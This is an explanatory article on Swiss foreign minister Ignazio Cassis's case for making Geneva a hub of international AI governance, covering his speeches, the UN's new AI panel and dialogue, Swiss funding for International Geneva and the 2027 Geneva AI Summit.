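# Ignazio Cassis's case for Geneva as a centre of international AI governance

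## Cassis, International Geneva and the UN's work on AI

Ignazio Cassis has been Switzerland's foreign minister since 2017. In speeches at the United Nations (UN), in Davos and in Geneva, he argues that Geneva should be one of the main places where governments work out how to govern new technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). Geneva is already the UN's second seat after New York. Switzerland is the host state for the international organisations based there, which means it grants them legal privileges and often helps with buildings and costs. Cassis's argument gained practical importance between 2024 and 2026, when UN member states created a standing scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI and had to decide where the work would happen and who would run it.

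### Cassis's offices

Cassis, a doctor, was born in 1961 in the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino. According to *Head of Department Ignazio Cassis* (2026), published by the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), he was Ticino's cantonal physician, a public health post, from 1997 to 2008. He entered the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, in 2007 for the liberal party FDP, and led its parliamentary group for two years before joining the government. Parliament elected him to the Federal Council, the seven-member Swiss government, on 20 September 2017, and he has headed the FDFA since 1 November of that year.

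One of Switzerland's seven ministers serves as president for a year, ranking during that time as "first among equals", in the words of the Swiss Federal Council's *The seven members of the Federal Council*. Cassis was president in 2022 and should be again in 2027, because parliament made him vice-president for 2026 and, by an unwritten rule dating from the first years of the federal state, the vice-president becomes president the following year. Bloomberg's *Swiss Parliament Elects Economy Chief Parmelin as President* already named him as next in line. On 4 December 2026, Fluri (2026) treated his second presidency as settled in *SVP macht Cassis' Pläne für das Bundesratsfoto kaputt*, in the newspaper Blick.

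Parliament had not yet voted on Cassis as president at that point. *Wahl der Bundespräsidentin oder des Bundespräsidenten*, a fact sheet from the parliamentary library (Parlamentsbibliothek), puts the secret ballot on the Wednesday of the winter session's second week, after members have filled any vacant government seat. Guy Parmelin, the economics minister and president for 2026, is leaving, and Swissinfo's *Candidates line up to replace Swiss government minister Parmelin* (2026) gave 9 December as the date for choosing his successor. That election was still ahead when Blick's *17 citoyens se sont lancés dans la course à la succession* (2026) appeared on 6 December. The vote on Cassis should therefore fall on 9 December too. Custom leaves little doubt about the result, but the size of the majority varies. Since 1979 presidents have won an average of 178 votes in the 246-member parliament,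 and one won with only 106.

The presidency is largely ceremonial, as Bloomberg noted, but a president can still play a substantive role. Karin Keller-Sutter, who held the post in 2025, took a direct part in tariff negotiations with the White House. The timing suits Cassis because Switzerland will host the next government AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, halfway through his expected term.

In 2026 he also chairs the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a Vienna-based regional security body of 57 states that include the United States and Russia. The war in Ukraine heads the Swiss programme for the year, and in February Cassis visited Kyiv and then Moscow, the first OSCE chair to go to Russia since 24 February 2022. One of the five priorities listed in the FDFA's *Switzerland assumes OSCE chairpersonship in 2026* is "Anticipating technologies", which includes a promise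 to link science and diplomacy in fields such as water, energy and digital security. That wording draws on anticipatory governance and science diplomacy, two ideas that recur in Cassis's Geneva speeches. Anticipatory governance means preparing rules and institutions for a technology before it is in wide use, and science diplomacy means using scientific cooperation and advice in relations between states.

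### Who speaks for Switzerland on AI

No single Swiss minister is responsible for AI. Cassis's department runs host-state policy, which covers how Switzerland treats the international organisations it hosts and the funding that helps keep them there. When the Federal Council adopted a 269-million-franc support package for Geneva in June 2025, Cassis presented it to the press. Switzerland's diplomats at the UN in Geneva also work for his department.

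Albert Rösti, who heads the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications, is responsible for telecommunications and much of digital policy. His department includes the Federal Office of Communications, which deals with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, so Rösti opens the AI meetings in Geneva. On 8 July 2026 he gave the opening address at AI for Good, the yearly AI summit that the ITU runs there with Switzerland as co-host. In the speech (Rösti, 2026, in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*), he said Switzerland would announce the dates and main priorities of its own 2027 summit that afternoon. Rösti's was also the only speech that Cassis's diplomats pointed readers to in *AI Week*, a page by the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations Office in Geneva about the three AI gatherings then under way.

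The two ministers make much the same claim for the city. Rösti told his audience that nowhere else has such a concentration of international organisations, scientific expertise, humanitarian actors and diplomatic institutions. Most of his address, though, was about useful applications of AI in fields such as healthcare, disaster response and food security, and he presented responsible innovation and technological progress as reinforcing each other. He said little about rules or which institutions should write them. The Swiss case for where governance should happen comes mainly from Cassis.

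### What International Geneva consists of

Swiss officials use the name International Geneva for the UN offices, other international organisations, diplomatic missions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) based in the city, taken together. Cassis gave its size at the press conference of 20 June 2025. His speaking notes, the Département fédéral des affaires étrangères' *Mesures sur le renforcement du rôle de la Suisse en tant qu'État-hôte* (2025) (the FDFA under its French name), contain these figures:

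| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| States represented | 183 |
| International staff | 32,000 |
| NGOs | more than 400 |
| Visiting delegates per year | 360,000 |
| International public spending per year | about 4 billion francs |
| Share of the canton's economic output | 11.4% |
| Share of Switzerland's economic output | nearly 1% |

The figures cover all of International Geneva, most of which has nothing to do with AI. More than a tenth of the cantonal economy depends on International Geneva, which explains why a Swiss foreign minister would campaign for the city.

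They also date from the start of a period of tighter funding. In the same statement, Cassis said that some member states, the United States first among them, were partly withdrawing their funding. A year later the Fondation pour Genève's *Genève Internationale* (2026), a bulletin for members of parliament who support the city's international role, included a survey of Geneva's NGOs. Of those interviewed, 30% expected to cut staff in 2026, 62% were interested in pooling resources, and 95% called their presence in Geneva essential. The last figure is weaker evidence of Geneva's appeal than it looks, because the survey could not include NGOs that had already left. The bulletin offers stronger evidence about the larger bodies, reporting that no international organisation had left as of June 2026.

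Three Geneva institutions matter most for AI, and each came to the subject through an older one.

The ITU now develops technical standards for AI, the agreed specifications that let equipment and software from different makers work together. These standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, but manufacturers often follow them anyway because building a product that works with nobody else's is costly. The ITU also runs AI for Good, which began in 2017 and brings together governments, companies and researchers to show what AI can do for the UN's development goals. The 2026 edition ran from 7 to 10 July.

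The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the UN agency for patents, trademarks, designs and copyright. It helps companies, researchers and individuals protect their work in several countries at once. AI raises awkward questions for intellectual property, such as whether a developer may train a model on protected books and music without permission, and whether anyone owns what the model produces. Since 2019, governments and others have discussed these questions in a series of public WIPO meetings called the WIPO Conversation. WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, is fairly relaxed about the subject. In an interview with the Fondation pour Genève, he placed AI in a line with the phonograph, cinema, radio and the internet, all of which the intellectual property system had to absorb, and said the task was to limit harmful uses and promote the benefits.

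The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private Swiss association, not a UN agency or an organisation of states. The Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the conduct of war, give it a formal role in protecting victims of armed conflict. Its main concern with AI is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. In 2021 it called on governments to adopt binding rules prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed to attack people. A group of government experts also discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva. In the Fondation pour Genève bulletin, the member of parliament Laurent Wehrli described the group's aim as drafting international norms that guarantee human control. He also asked whether the world needs a new Geneva Convention for AI in war.

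Other organizations in the Geneva area play a smaller part. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers international trade rules, which affect AI through digital services and goods such as chips. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes voluntary industry standards, including some for managing AI systems. CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the French border, has no role in governing AI, but people who want governments to build AI research facilities together often cite it as a model. Switzerland also backs the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation that forecasts scientific advances and proposes responses to them.

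Geneva therefore has considerable expertise in particular questions about AI, but none of these institutions has a mandate to deal with AI as a whole. The UN's member states created bodies for that purpose only in 2025, through the General Assembly in New York.

### The UN's AI bodies

The new arrangements go back to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue open to every country. Member states took up both ideas in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation and AI that they adopted in September 2024 as part of a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. The Compact is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Governments will review it during the General Assembly session that opens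 in September 2027.

General Assembly resolution 79/325, which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, turned the two proposals into institutions.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). It has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The co-chairs, whom the members elected in March, are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel's task is to write a yearly report assessing existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It may also write shorter briefs on subjects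 of its choice. It does not set rules or recommend particular policies, and the UN has no power to review or approve its findings.

The Panel's scope excludes military AI, so it does not cover the weapons questions that the ICRC and the government experts in Geneva work on. This matters to the argument that the city's humanitarian tradition is a reason to place the UN's new AI work there.

The second institution is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society, and where the Panel presents its report. The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, back to back with AI for Good, and the next is due in New York in May 2027. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue counts over 3,000 participants in Geneva, including delegations from 163 of the 193 member states, more than 60 ministers and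 six heads of state or government. They had a preliminary version of the Panel's report, published on 1 July. The discussions covered four themes: the opportunities and wider implications of AI, the gap between countries that have the technology and those that lack it, safety, and human rights.

By design, the Global Dialogue produces a summary by its co-chairs rather than a text negotiated by governments. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, and they write the summary in their own name. The 2026 summary lists broad points of agreement, such as the need to protect children and the observation that no government or company can govern AI alone. The United Nations argues that this format lets every country take part on an equal footing, free of the constraints of formal negotiation. That is a reasonable argument for a first meeting of so many states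 with such unequal stakes in the technology. But because the meeting makes no binding rules, hosting it gives a city a large conference and some influence over who meets whom, but no say over such rules.

Staff in several cities support the two institutions. The Global Dialogue has a joint secretariat of four bodies: the ITU in Geneva, UNESCO in Paris, and two parts of the UN Secretariat in New York, the Secretary-General's office and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first session. ODET, led by Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates the Scientific Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. Apart from serving as a venue, Geneva has a formal role in the UN's work on AI chiefly through the ITU.

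### The government AI summits

The UN's AI meetings are easily confused by name with a separate series of AI summits hosted by national governments. The series began in November 2023, when the British government invited ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI systems. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss, so the subject has changed with the host. The Bletchley Park summit was mainly about safety, whereas the New Delhi summit, in Wehrli's account, was largely about software, the sharing of knowledge and access to chips.

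The series has its own scientific report, the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Bengio also chairs that report, so he leads the expert work in both systems, although neither is accountable to the other.

The Geneva AI Summit 2027, set for 21 and 22 June, belongs to this series. Switzerland will host it by agreement with other governments, without a mandate from the General Assembly, and will have freedom over the agenda and guest list that it lacked when the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in 2026.

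## What Cassis argues in his speeches

Cassis has made his case for Geneva in parts, to different audiences, since 2022. In his early speeches he claimed a leading role for the city in world affairs generally and mentioned technology as one item in a list. From 2024 technology became a main subject, although he rarely said more than a sentence or two about AI specifically.

### Early claims for the city

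On 20 September 2022, during his first presidency, Cassis spoke for Switzerland in the UN General Assembly's annual general debate in New York. He condemned Russia's attack on Ukraine and described what Switzerland could offer as a mediator and conference host. He said International Geneva was "the centre of multilateral diplomacy" on global governance, peace, human rights, disarmament, the environment and health, "but also in terms of anticipating technological challenges". The sentence appears in the Swiss government's *President Cassis underlines Switzerland's strengths in multilateral work before UN General Assembly* (2022) and in the FDFA's running account of his visit, *77th session of the UN General Assembly* (2022), neither of which mentions AI.

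He went further in November 2022 at the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation, where he called Geneva the "capital of global governance", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss president makes case for multilateralism*. That label covered governance of every kind. The same month, at a summit of French-speaking countries in Djerba, Tunisia, he told delegates that Geneva was good ground for digital cooperation because so many organisations there worked on digital technology, alongside universities and companies, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss president plugs International Geneva at Francophonie summit*. He had given no such reason for the Paris label, but he has relied on much the same one since.

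He also spoke at a Geneva Day in Davos, an event that promotes the city during the World Economic Forum, most likely in January 2023. In remarks published by GESDA, he said that new technologies, science and anticipation had to play a key part in redefining multilateralism, and that Geneva "could be a decisive player" in that process.

### The Security Council in October 2024

Switzerland sat on the UN Security Council in 2023 and 2024 and held its monthly presidency in October 2024, which let it choose the subject of a few meetings. Cassis used the presidency to chair a briefing in New York on 21 October about how scientific advances affect peace and security. He had already raised the subject with a smaller group at GESDA's 2024 summit, where he hosted talks on science and diplomacy for the heads of four international organisations and government representatives from five countries, including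 India and Poland (GESDA, 2025).

Cassis's statement to the Council, *Anticiper l’impact des développements scientifiques sur la paix et la sécurité internationales* (2024), contains his most concrete passage on AI. He said that neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the nervous system) might soon make soldiers more precise and less sensitive to pain, and even let them control additional limbs or see in the dark. Combined with AI, it would allow extremely fast decisions. He said this raised the question of who controls such decisions in war and how to make sure that the Geneva Conventions still apply.

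Cassis asked the Council to keep scientific questions under review, draw on outside experts and on bodies such as GESDA, and consider the effects on peace operations. He also wanted the Secretary-General to inform it regularly, either in a yearly briefing or in the reports already on its agenda. Otherwise, he warned, rules would arrive after the debate was over. He mentioned International Geneva only near the end, as a source of knowledge and scientific partnerships that Switzerland would share, and did not ask the Council to place any work there.

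The Council adopted a presidential statement, which all fifteen members have to accept but which does not bind states as a resolution can. Cassis said a year later that, under the Swiss presidency, the Council had recognised the link between scientific progress and peace for the first time. This gave him a precedent to cite but committed states to little. Switzerland's term ended ten weeks after the meeting, so it was up to other members to keep the subject on the agenda.

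### Geneva, Davos and CERN

Cassis stated his ambition for Geneva most clearly in *Geopolitics of knowledge*, a speech he gave at the GESDA summit there on 15 October 2025. He wanted to make the city "a true hub for science diplomacy and anticipatory governance". He said that quantum computing, neurotechnology and synthetic biology were advancing faster than politics could follow, but he did not name AI anywhere in the speech. He also said that rivalry between states was hampering scientific cooperation and that science itself was under attack. Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign minister warns against global tensions over science* noted that he made this last complaint without naming Donald Trump.

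Cassis mentioned AI briefly in *Geneva Day* (2026), his speech in Davos on 20 January 2026. Speaking to an audience that included officials from the canton and the city, he mainly discussed how to make international cooperation work better at lower cost. He conceded that the results of cooperation so far justified only partial optimism. He called Geneva a "laboratory" in which governments could test and refine new ways of cooperating. Few places, he argued, combined so much historical legitimacy, technical expertise, stability, operational capacity and openness, and Switzerland added a neutral and predictable setting. He mentioned AI while discussing new technologies, the last part of the government's four-part host-state strategy. He said closer links between science and diplomacy were now essential in fields ranging from global health to "AI and digital governance".

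Cassis's longest treatment of the subject is *Conférence OSCE «Anticipation des technologies»* (2026), his opening address to a conference at CERN on 7 May. He spoke as chair of the OSCE to delegations from its member states, the head of UNESCO, and representatives of the UN and CERN. He began with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*, films that audiences once took for science fiction and that he now read as warnings. He said their questions about who controls technology and who decides had become "questions of power". He saw the main strategic danger as "political lag", the gap between what technology can do and what governments have regulated.

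Cassis praised Geneva in one sentence of that address, as a place where science, diplomacy and responsibility meet. He asked the Vienna-based OSCE to treat technology as a priority in all its work, from military security to human rights.

### His UN weeks since 2022

The Swiss president of the year, not Cassis, gave the country's main speech at the opening of the General Assembly in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Cassis's own appearances dealt with other matters.

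President Viola Amherd spoke at the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024 (*Address by President Viola Amherd at the UN Summit of the Future*, 2024), where states adopted the Global Digital Compact and with it the plan for the UN's AI bodies. Cassis's message that week was about dialogue with Russia, judging by The Swiss Times' *Cassis calls for dialog with Russia at the UN*.

A year later, just after the General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, Cassis gave a speech on attacks on humanitarian workers (*80a Assemblea generale dell’ONU*, 22 September 2025). The FDFA's *Ignazio Cassis reaffirms Switzerland's foreign policy priorities at 80th UN General Assembly* (2025) lists missing persons, the OSCE, Ukraine and the Middle East among his other subjects that week, but does not mention AI or Geneva as a centre for technology. The Federal Department of Finance's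 *In New York President Karin Keller-Sutter emphasises the responsibility of states* (2025) reports that Keller-Sutter spoke in the general debate about security and freedom.

For the opening of the UN General Assembly in New York in 2026, the Swiss government assigned the official address to Guy Parmelin and current geopolitical questions to Cassis (Swiss government, *Swiss participation at opening of UN General Assembly in New York*, 2026). Parmelin appealed to leaders to show that cooperation was still possible (Swissinfo, *Swiss president calls for unity at UN*, 2026), while Cassis pursued peace diplomacy (Swissinfo, *Switzerland maintains efforts to find global peace*, 2026). Albert Rösti, rather than Cassis, was the Swiss minister who spoke at the first Global Dialogue in July, and he argued that AI governance must put people at the centre (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely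 multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026).

If parliament elects Cassis president for 2027, his next chance to argue for Geneva should come that September, when he can expect to address the UN General Assembly at the start of its session. Governments will review the Global Digital Compact during that session.

### The argument step by step

Cassis does not lay out his reasoning as a single chain in any of these speeches, but together they support this reconstruction:

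1. Technology develops faster than governments can make rules for it.
2. The gap breeds mistrust between states and makes miscalculation and escalation more likely.
3. Scientists and diplomats can narrow the gap by working together before a technology causes a crisis.
4. Geneva has both groups, in a neutral country with long experience as a host.
5. Governments should therefore build the governance of new technologies there.

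The UN's timetable supports the claim about speed. Its advisory body on AI dates from 2023, and the Scientific Panel's first, preliminary report came only in July 2026. But speed causes different problems for different technologies. Governments can still prepare in advance for large quantum computers and most brain implants, but AI is already in wide use. They have to catch up with much of it, and a method for spotting distant breakthroughs helps less with that.

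Cassis argues that the gap leads to conflict by reducing predictability, and in the CERN address he said that deterrence becomes unstable without it. He gave no actual case, but the mechanism is easy to infer for weapons. A government that cannot tell what a rival's system will do, or what limits the rival has put on it, has reason to assume the worst, and fast automated decisions leave less time to correct a mistake. The reasoning applies poorly to civilian questions such as copyright or access to computing power, so it is strongest on military AI, which member states excluded from the Scientific Panel's work. Cassis himself also blamed mistrust on the return of war and great-power rivalry, which better technology rules would not remove.

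Early contact between scientists and diplomats can plausibly help where governments lack information. A shared assessment of what a system can do removes one cause of disagreement, and the UN set up its panel for a similar purpose. Early contact helps less where governments understand a technology well but want different things from it. For example, neither the Geneva-based ICRC's call for binding rules on autonomous weapons nor the government experts' talks in the city had led to a treaty by December 2026. Early contact may still be necessary for good rules, but it has not been sufficient. It also has to reach the companies that build the technology, as Cassis acknowledged at CERN when he said that innovation no longer comes mainly from states.

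Cassis is right that Geneva has the diplomats, since most of the world's states are represented there. Neutrality and experience are also advantages for a host, since rivals need somewhere to meet, but they have a limit that he has described himself. In New York in September 2026, he said that Bern could make talks possible but lacked the United States' power to force warring parties into a compromise, as Heimann (2026) reported in *Cassis vor der UNO*. He was talking about wars, but the same applies to AI, where a host can bring the leading powers together without being able to make them agree.

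Cassis's conclusion that AI governance belongs in Geneva does not follow from the rest of his argument. Expert advice, negotiation, the adoption of rules and their enforcement are separate jobs, and governments often give them to bodies in different places. Cassis's own record shows this. He took ideas that GESDA had developed in Geneva to the Security Council in New York, and in 2025 he announced a follow-up meeting on quantum computing, also in New York. At a conference at CERN in Geneva, he sought action from an organisation based in Vienna. If Geneva's experts can inform decisions made elsewhere, their presence is a reason to consult them but only a weak reason to move the decisions to Geneva.

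Cassis's conclusion also depends on the premise that rules turn out better when the people who advise on them and the people who negotiate them work in the same city. There is some reason to believe this, since officials who meet every week can test proposals informally, and a small country can cover AI talks more cheaply with diplomats who already follow telecommunications and trade nearby. Cassis came close to saying so in Davos, when he praised the way Geneva's organisations cooperate across boundaries and called for results at lower cost. But he did not offer the evidence his conclusion most needs, an example of proximity producing a better or faster agreement.

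Cassis's own claims are also more limited than those in the reconstruction. He calls Geneva a "hub" or a "laboratory", which could mean a place for advice and experiment while governments decide elsewhere. He clearly goes further only in the Davos speech, where he says that Geneva is where states debate and negotiate norms. In his four main speeches on technology from 2024 to 2026, he did not mention the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, or ask the UN to base either in Geneva.

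### "Focused multilateralism"

At CERN, Cassis called for "focused multilateralism", in which governments act "where it matters most" rather than try to regulate everything at once. He set three priorities: to identify technologies before they cause crises, to assess them jointly so that states' views diverge less, and to cooperate where interests still converge.

The phrase was new in these speeches, but Cassis had made the point before. In the General Assembly in 2022 he had already urged the UN to return to its core work, and in Davos he asked Geneva's organisations to put impact ahead of volume. The same idea is also government policy. The Federal Council favours a "targeted, effective and subsidiary" multilateralism, where subsidiary means that international bodies should take on only what states cannot do well by themselves. Cassis reconciles this policy with adding AI to the agenda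 by treating technology as part of existing work on security, and he told the OSCE that it should not be an additional topic.

Applied to AI, this approach favours narrow agreements over a general treaty or a single world agency. That would suit Geneva, whose institutions each deal with one part of the subject, though Cassis has not drawn the connection himself. The approach's weakness is that he wants governments to act where it matters most and where their interests converge, but does not say which should take priority if the two differ. For example, he names delegating military decisions to machines as one of the gravest dangers, but rival powers have strong reasons to avoid committing to limits on it.

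### What he says about the risks of AI

One of the two dangers that stand out in the speeches is the loss of human control over decisions in war. In 2024 Cassis said that AI and neurotechnology would make this possible. By May 2026 he described it as under way, saying that decision-making in warfare was accelerating and that people sometimes delegated it. He also spoke differently about the law. He had asked the Security Council how to ensure that the Geneva Conventions apply, whereas at CERN he said that the challenge was no longer their interpretation but their relevance. Taken literally, this is a much larger doubt, because it suggests that the existing texts may not be enough, though he did not propose to amend them.

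The other danger Cassis sees is dependence. At CERN he divided the world into those who design technologies, those who regulate them and those who depend on them, and said that this hierarchy creates economic, political and military inequality. In *Stability in turbulent times* (2026), his speech to a Basel think tank on 24 August, he listed technology with energy and supply chains among the issues that had suddenly become geopolitical. The division helps explain why a country without the largest AI companies would care where rules are made. A difficulty for his case is that the states and companies that design the technology gain from the hierarchy and have the least reason to let others regulate it.

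He says little about dangers unrelated to security and power. The films he cited at CERN raise the possibility that people lose control of intelligent machines, but the concrete consequences he listed were military decisions, cybersecurity and programmable biology. In these speeches he does not discuss how developers should test advanced systems or who should be liable for harm, and he proposes no specific rules for AI, such as a ban on certain weapons or a required level of human control. His proposals concern how governments should learn about technology and consult each other, and would apply equally to other technologies, such as quantum computing.

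That is partly because he seldom treats AI separately, as a comparison of the four speeches shows:

| Speech | Technologies he named | Geneva bodies he named |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council, October 2024 | AI, neurotechnology, quantum technology | GESDA and its projects |
| GESDA summit, October 2025 | Quantum computing, neurotechnology, synthetic biology, brain-computer interfaces | GESDA and its projects |
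| Davos, January 2026 | AI | None |
| CERN, May 2026 | AI, quantum computing, neurotechnology | GESDA, and CERN in his greeting |

The grouping reflects GESDA's interests. Its first large projects were on quantum computing, training in science diplomacy and brain-computer interfaces. AI became central to its summit only in October 2026, eight months before the government AI summit in Geneva. GESDA's director general said then that AI would be everywhere on the agenda, according to La Télé's *L'IA et les records de vitesse de la science* (2026).

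Cassis did not name the ITU, WIPO or the ICRC in any of the four speeches. He may have left out the ITU because Rösti is responsible for telecommunications in Bern. The omission of the ICRC is harder to explain, because Cassis twice invoked the Geneva Conventions and the ICRC has a detailed position on the weapons that worry him. All three bodies already do practical work on AI, from technical standards to the law of war, whereas GESDA forecasts and proposes but cannot set rules. By leaving them out, Cassis omits the best evidence that Geneva already governs any part of AI.

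## What Switzerland has offered to attract AI governance

Switzerland has backed Cassis's speeches with money, new institutions and a bid to host a government AI summit. Most of the money goes on buildings, rents and conferences, and its main purpose is to keep organisations already in Geneva from leaving.

### The 269-million-franc package

Cassis presented the support package in Bern on 20 June 2025 as about 83 million francs of urgent aid for 2025 and 2026, about 110 million for host-state policy from 2026 to 2029, and 78 million for buildings. These rounded figures, from the speaking notes of the Département fédéral des affaires étrangères, add up to 271 million. The Swiss Federal Council's dispatch to parliament, *Message concernant les mesures à mettre en œuvre pour renforcer le rôle* (2025), lists 82.2 million for urgent aid and 108.9 million for host-state policy, which gives the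 official total.

Much of that total is not new spending. Each year's urgent aid consists of 21.5 million francs in extra spending and about 20 million in loan repayments that international organisations may postpone if they keep their essential work and jobs in Geneva for ten years. The 78 million is an interest-free 50-year loan to the foundation that owns many of the organisations' buildings. It will help renovate four of those buildings, including the main conference centre and the headquarters of the UN refugee agency. The government had already planned to spend 104 million of the 108.9 million. Spending beyond earlier plans therefore comes to roughly 48 million francs, less than a fifth of the total.

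The host-state budget has four priorities:

| Priority | Francs, 2026–2029 | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Reception of organisations | 33.2 million | Rent subsidies, conferences, help for new arrivals |
| Infrastructure | 51.8 million | Conference centres, buildings, security |
| Partnerships | 10.4 million | Platforms linking researchers, NGOs and international organisations |
| Governance of new technologies | 13.5 million | Science diplomacy, including GESDA |

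The sum for new technologies averages 3.38 million francs a year, about an eighth of the host-state budget and a twentieth of the whole package. It covers AI, quantum computing and other fields, and the dispatch gives no separate figure for AI. Only the payments for the first two years are firm. The government wants the institutions it supports to raise more of their own money, so it will review its share in 2027 and confirm the payments for 2028 and 2029 later.

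Parliament approved the main spending ceiling of 122.6 million francs, which combines most of the host-state budget with the urgent spending for 2026. Some parties tried to halve it and the left wanted 152.6 million, but Parliament kept the government's figure, and the Senate passed it by 36 votes to three, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland raises funding for International Geneva*. So support for International Geneva is broad and does not depend on Cassis alone.

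### Why Geneva needed the money

Many organisations in Geneva were short of cash by mid-2025 because they had lost contributions from the United States and other governments. Swissinfo's *Switzerland budgets CHF269 million for International Geneva* reported that they were cutting staff or considering a move abroad.

The UN was also looking for savings. In March 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres had launched UN80, a reform programme to improve efficiency, review the tasks member states have given the organisation, and adapt its structure. Switzerland supports those aims, but the Swiss Federal Council warned parliament that Geneva and New York, both expensive cities, were the most exposed to relocations, and that other states, some of them neighbours, were making attractive offers. Part of the UN's humanitarian office had already moved to Istanbul.

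Cassis telephoned Guterres the day before the press conference to make sure the UN reform would take the Swiss measures into account. According to Cassis, Guterres called Geneva an indispensable strategic centre of the UN system. This reassured the Swiss but did not commit the UN to anything specific.

So the package mainly defended what Geneva already had, where health and humanitarian organisations were hit hardest. Cassis did not mention AI in his prepared statement. Less than three weeks later, on 8 July 2025, a senior official from his department cited the 269 million francs at the opening of AI for Good, in a speech written for Guy Parmelin. The official called Geneva a recognised hub for governing technology and said that Switzerland now also wanted it to be a "technology deployment hub", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Welcome address* (2025). It would be misleading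 to present the whole sum as an investment in AI governance, although the money helps AI work indirectly, since the ITU is among the organisations that have received Swiss building loans.

### GESDA, the Open Quantum Institute and ICAIN

The Swiss federal government and the canton of Geneva also founded GESDA in 2019. Its main product is the Science Breakthrough Radar, a yearly publication in which scientists forecast developments in 40 subjects over the next five, ten and 25 years. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the Radar has had more than 2,100 contributors from 87 countries since 2021 and lists 348 anticipated breakthroughs. GESDA has since added a training programme for officials and others who will have to deal with new technologies.

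These figures measure activity, not how accurate the forecasts were or whether they led any government to change a policy. GESDA's clearest diplomatic result is the Security Council's 2024 presidential statement, for which Switzerland drew on GESDA's expertise.

GESDA turned a forecast into an organisation in 2023, when it launched the Open Quantum Institute. CERN agreed to host the institute for a three-year pilot phase. The institute looks for uses of quantum computing that would serve the UN's development goals, brings together researchers, companies and international organisations, and tries to give more countries access to the technology.

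Of Switzerland's offers, only the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) deals directly with AI. Switzerland launched it with its two federal technical universities, two supercomputing centres and foreign partners to help researchers who lack computing power take part in AI research. In the July 2025 speech, the government described ICAIN's aims and partners but reported no results. The dispatch's chapter on new technologies does not mention ICAIN, so ICAIN's funding probably comes from elsewhere.

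ICAIN responds to Cassis's concern that most countries depend on the few that design technology. More computing power for researchers would reduce that dependence a little. But GESDA, ICAIN and the Open Quantum Institute do not make rules or supervise AI developers.

The government also tells parliament that half of the world's digital policy negotiations take place in Geneva. The estimate comes from the Geneva Internet Platform, a digital policy information service that Switzerland helps fund. It is hard to interpret because negotiations over a technical standard and over a treaty differ in importance.

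### The bid for the 2027 summit

Rösti, not Cassis, first proposed an AI summit in Geneva. Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland* reported that he suggested holding it in 2026 during the Paris summit in February 2025, saying it would be a good way to position Switzerland with its universities and companies.

The Swiss Federal Council decided to seek the 2027 summit on 25 June 2025, five days after Cassis presented the funding package. It asked Rösti's and Cassis's departments to organise the event together. It said in *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) that a summit would let Switzerland take part in the debate on international governance, strengthen its reputation as a research centre and draw attention to international law and fundamental rights. It expected no additional cost, because the money would come from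 existing budgets, sponsors and other third parties.

On 28 January 2026 the government confirmed the plan and said it had secured the funding. By then Rösti's department had completed the preparations with support from Cassis's, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Parmelin, as president, publicly announced the plan in New Delhi on 19 February (Swiss government, *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi*, 2026). He called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" and promised to work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*).

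The summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre next to Geneva airport, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists the summit alongside the ITU's next AI for Good, so visitors could attend both.

On 12 August 2026 the government settled the outline of the 2027 Geneva AI summit. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The main event should cost around 6 million francs. Sponsors may contribute but will have no influence on the agenda or the political results, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is not much for an international summit, and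 Rösti conceded in September that the budget was rather small, but 6 million francs is nearly half of what the government has set aside for the governance of new technologies over four years.

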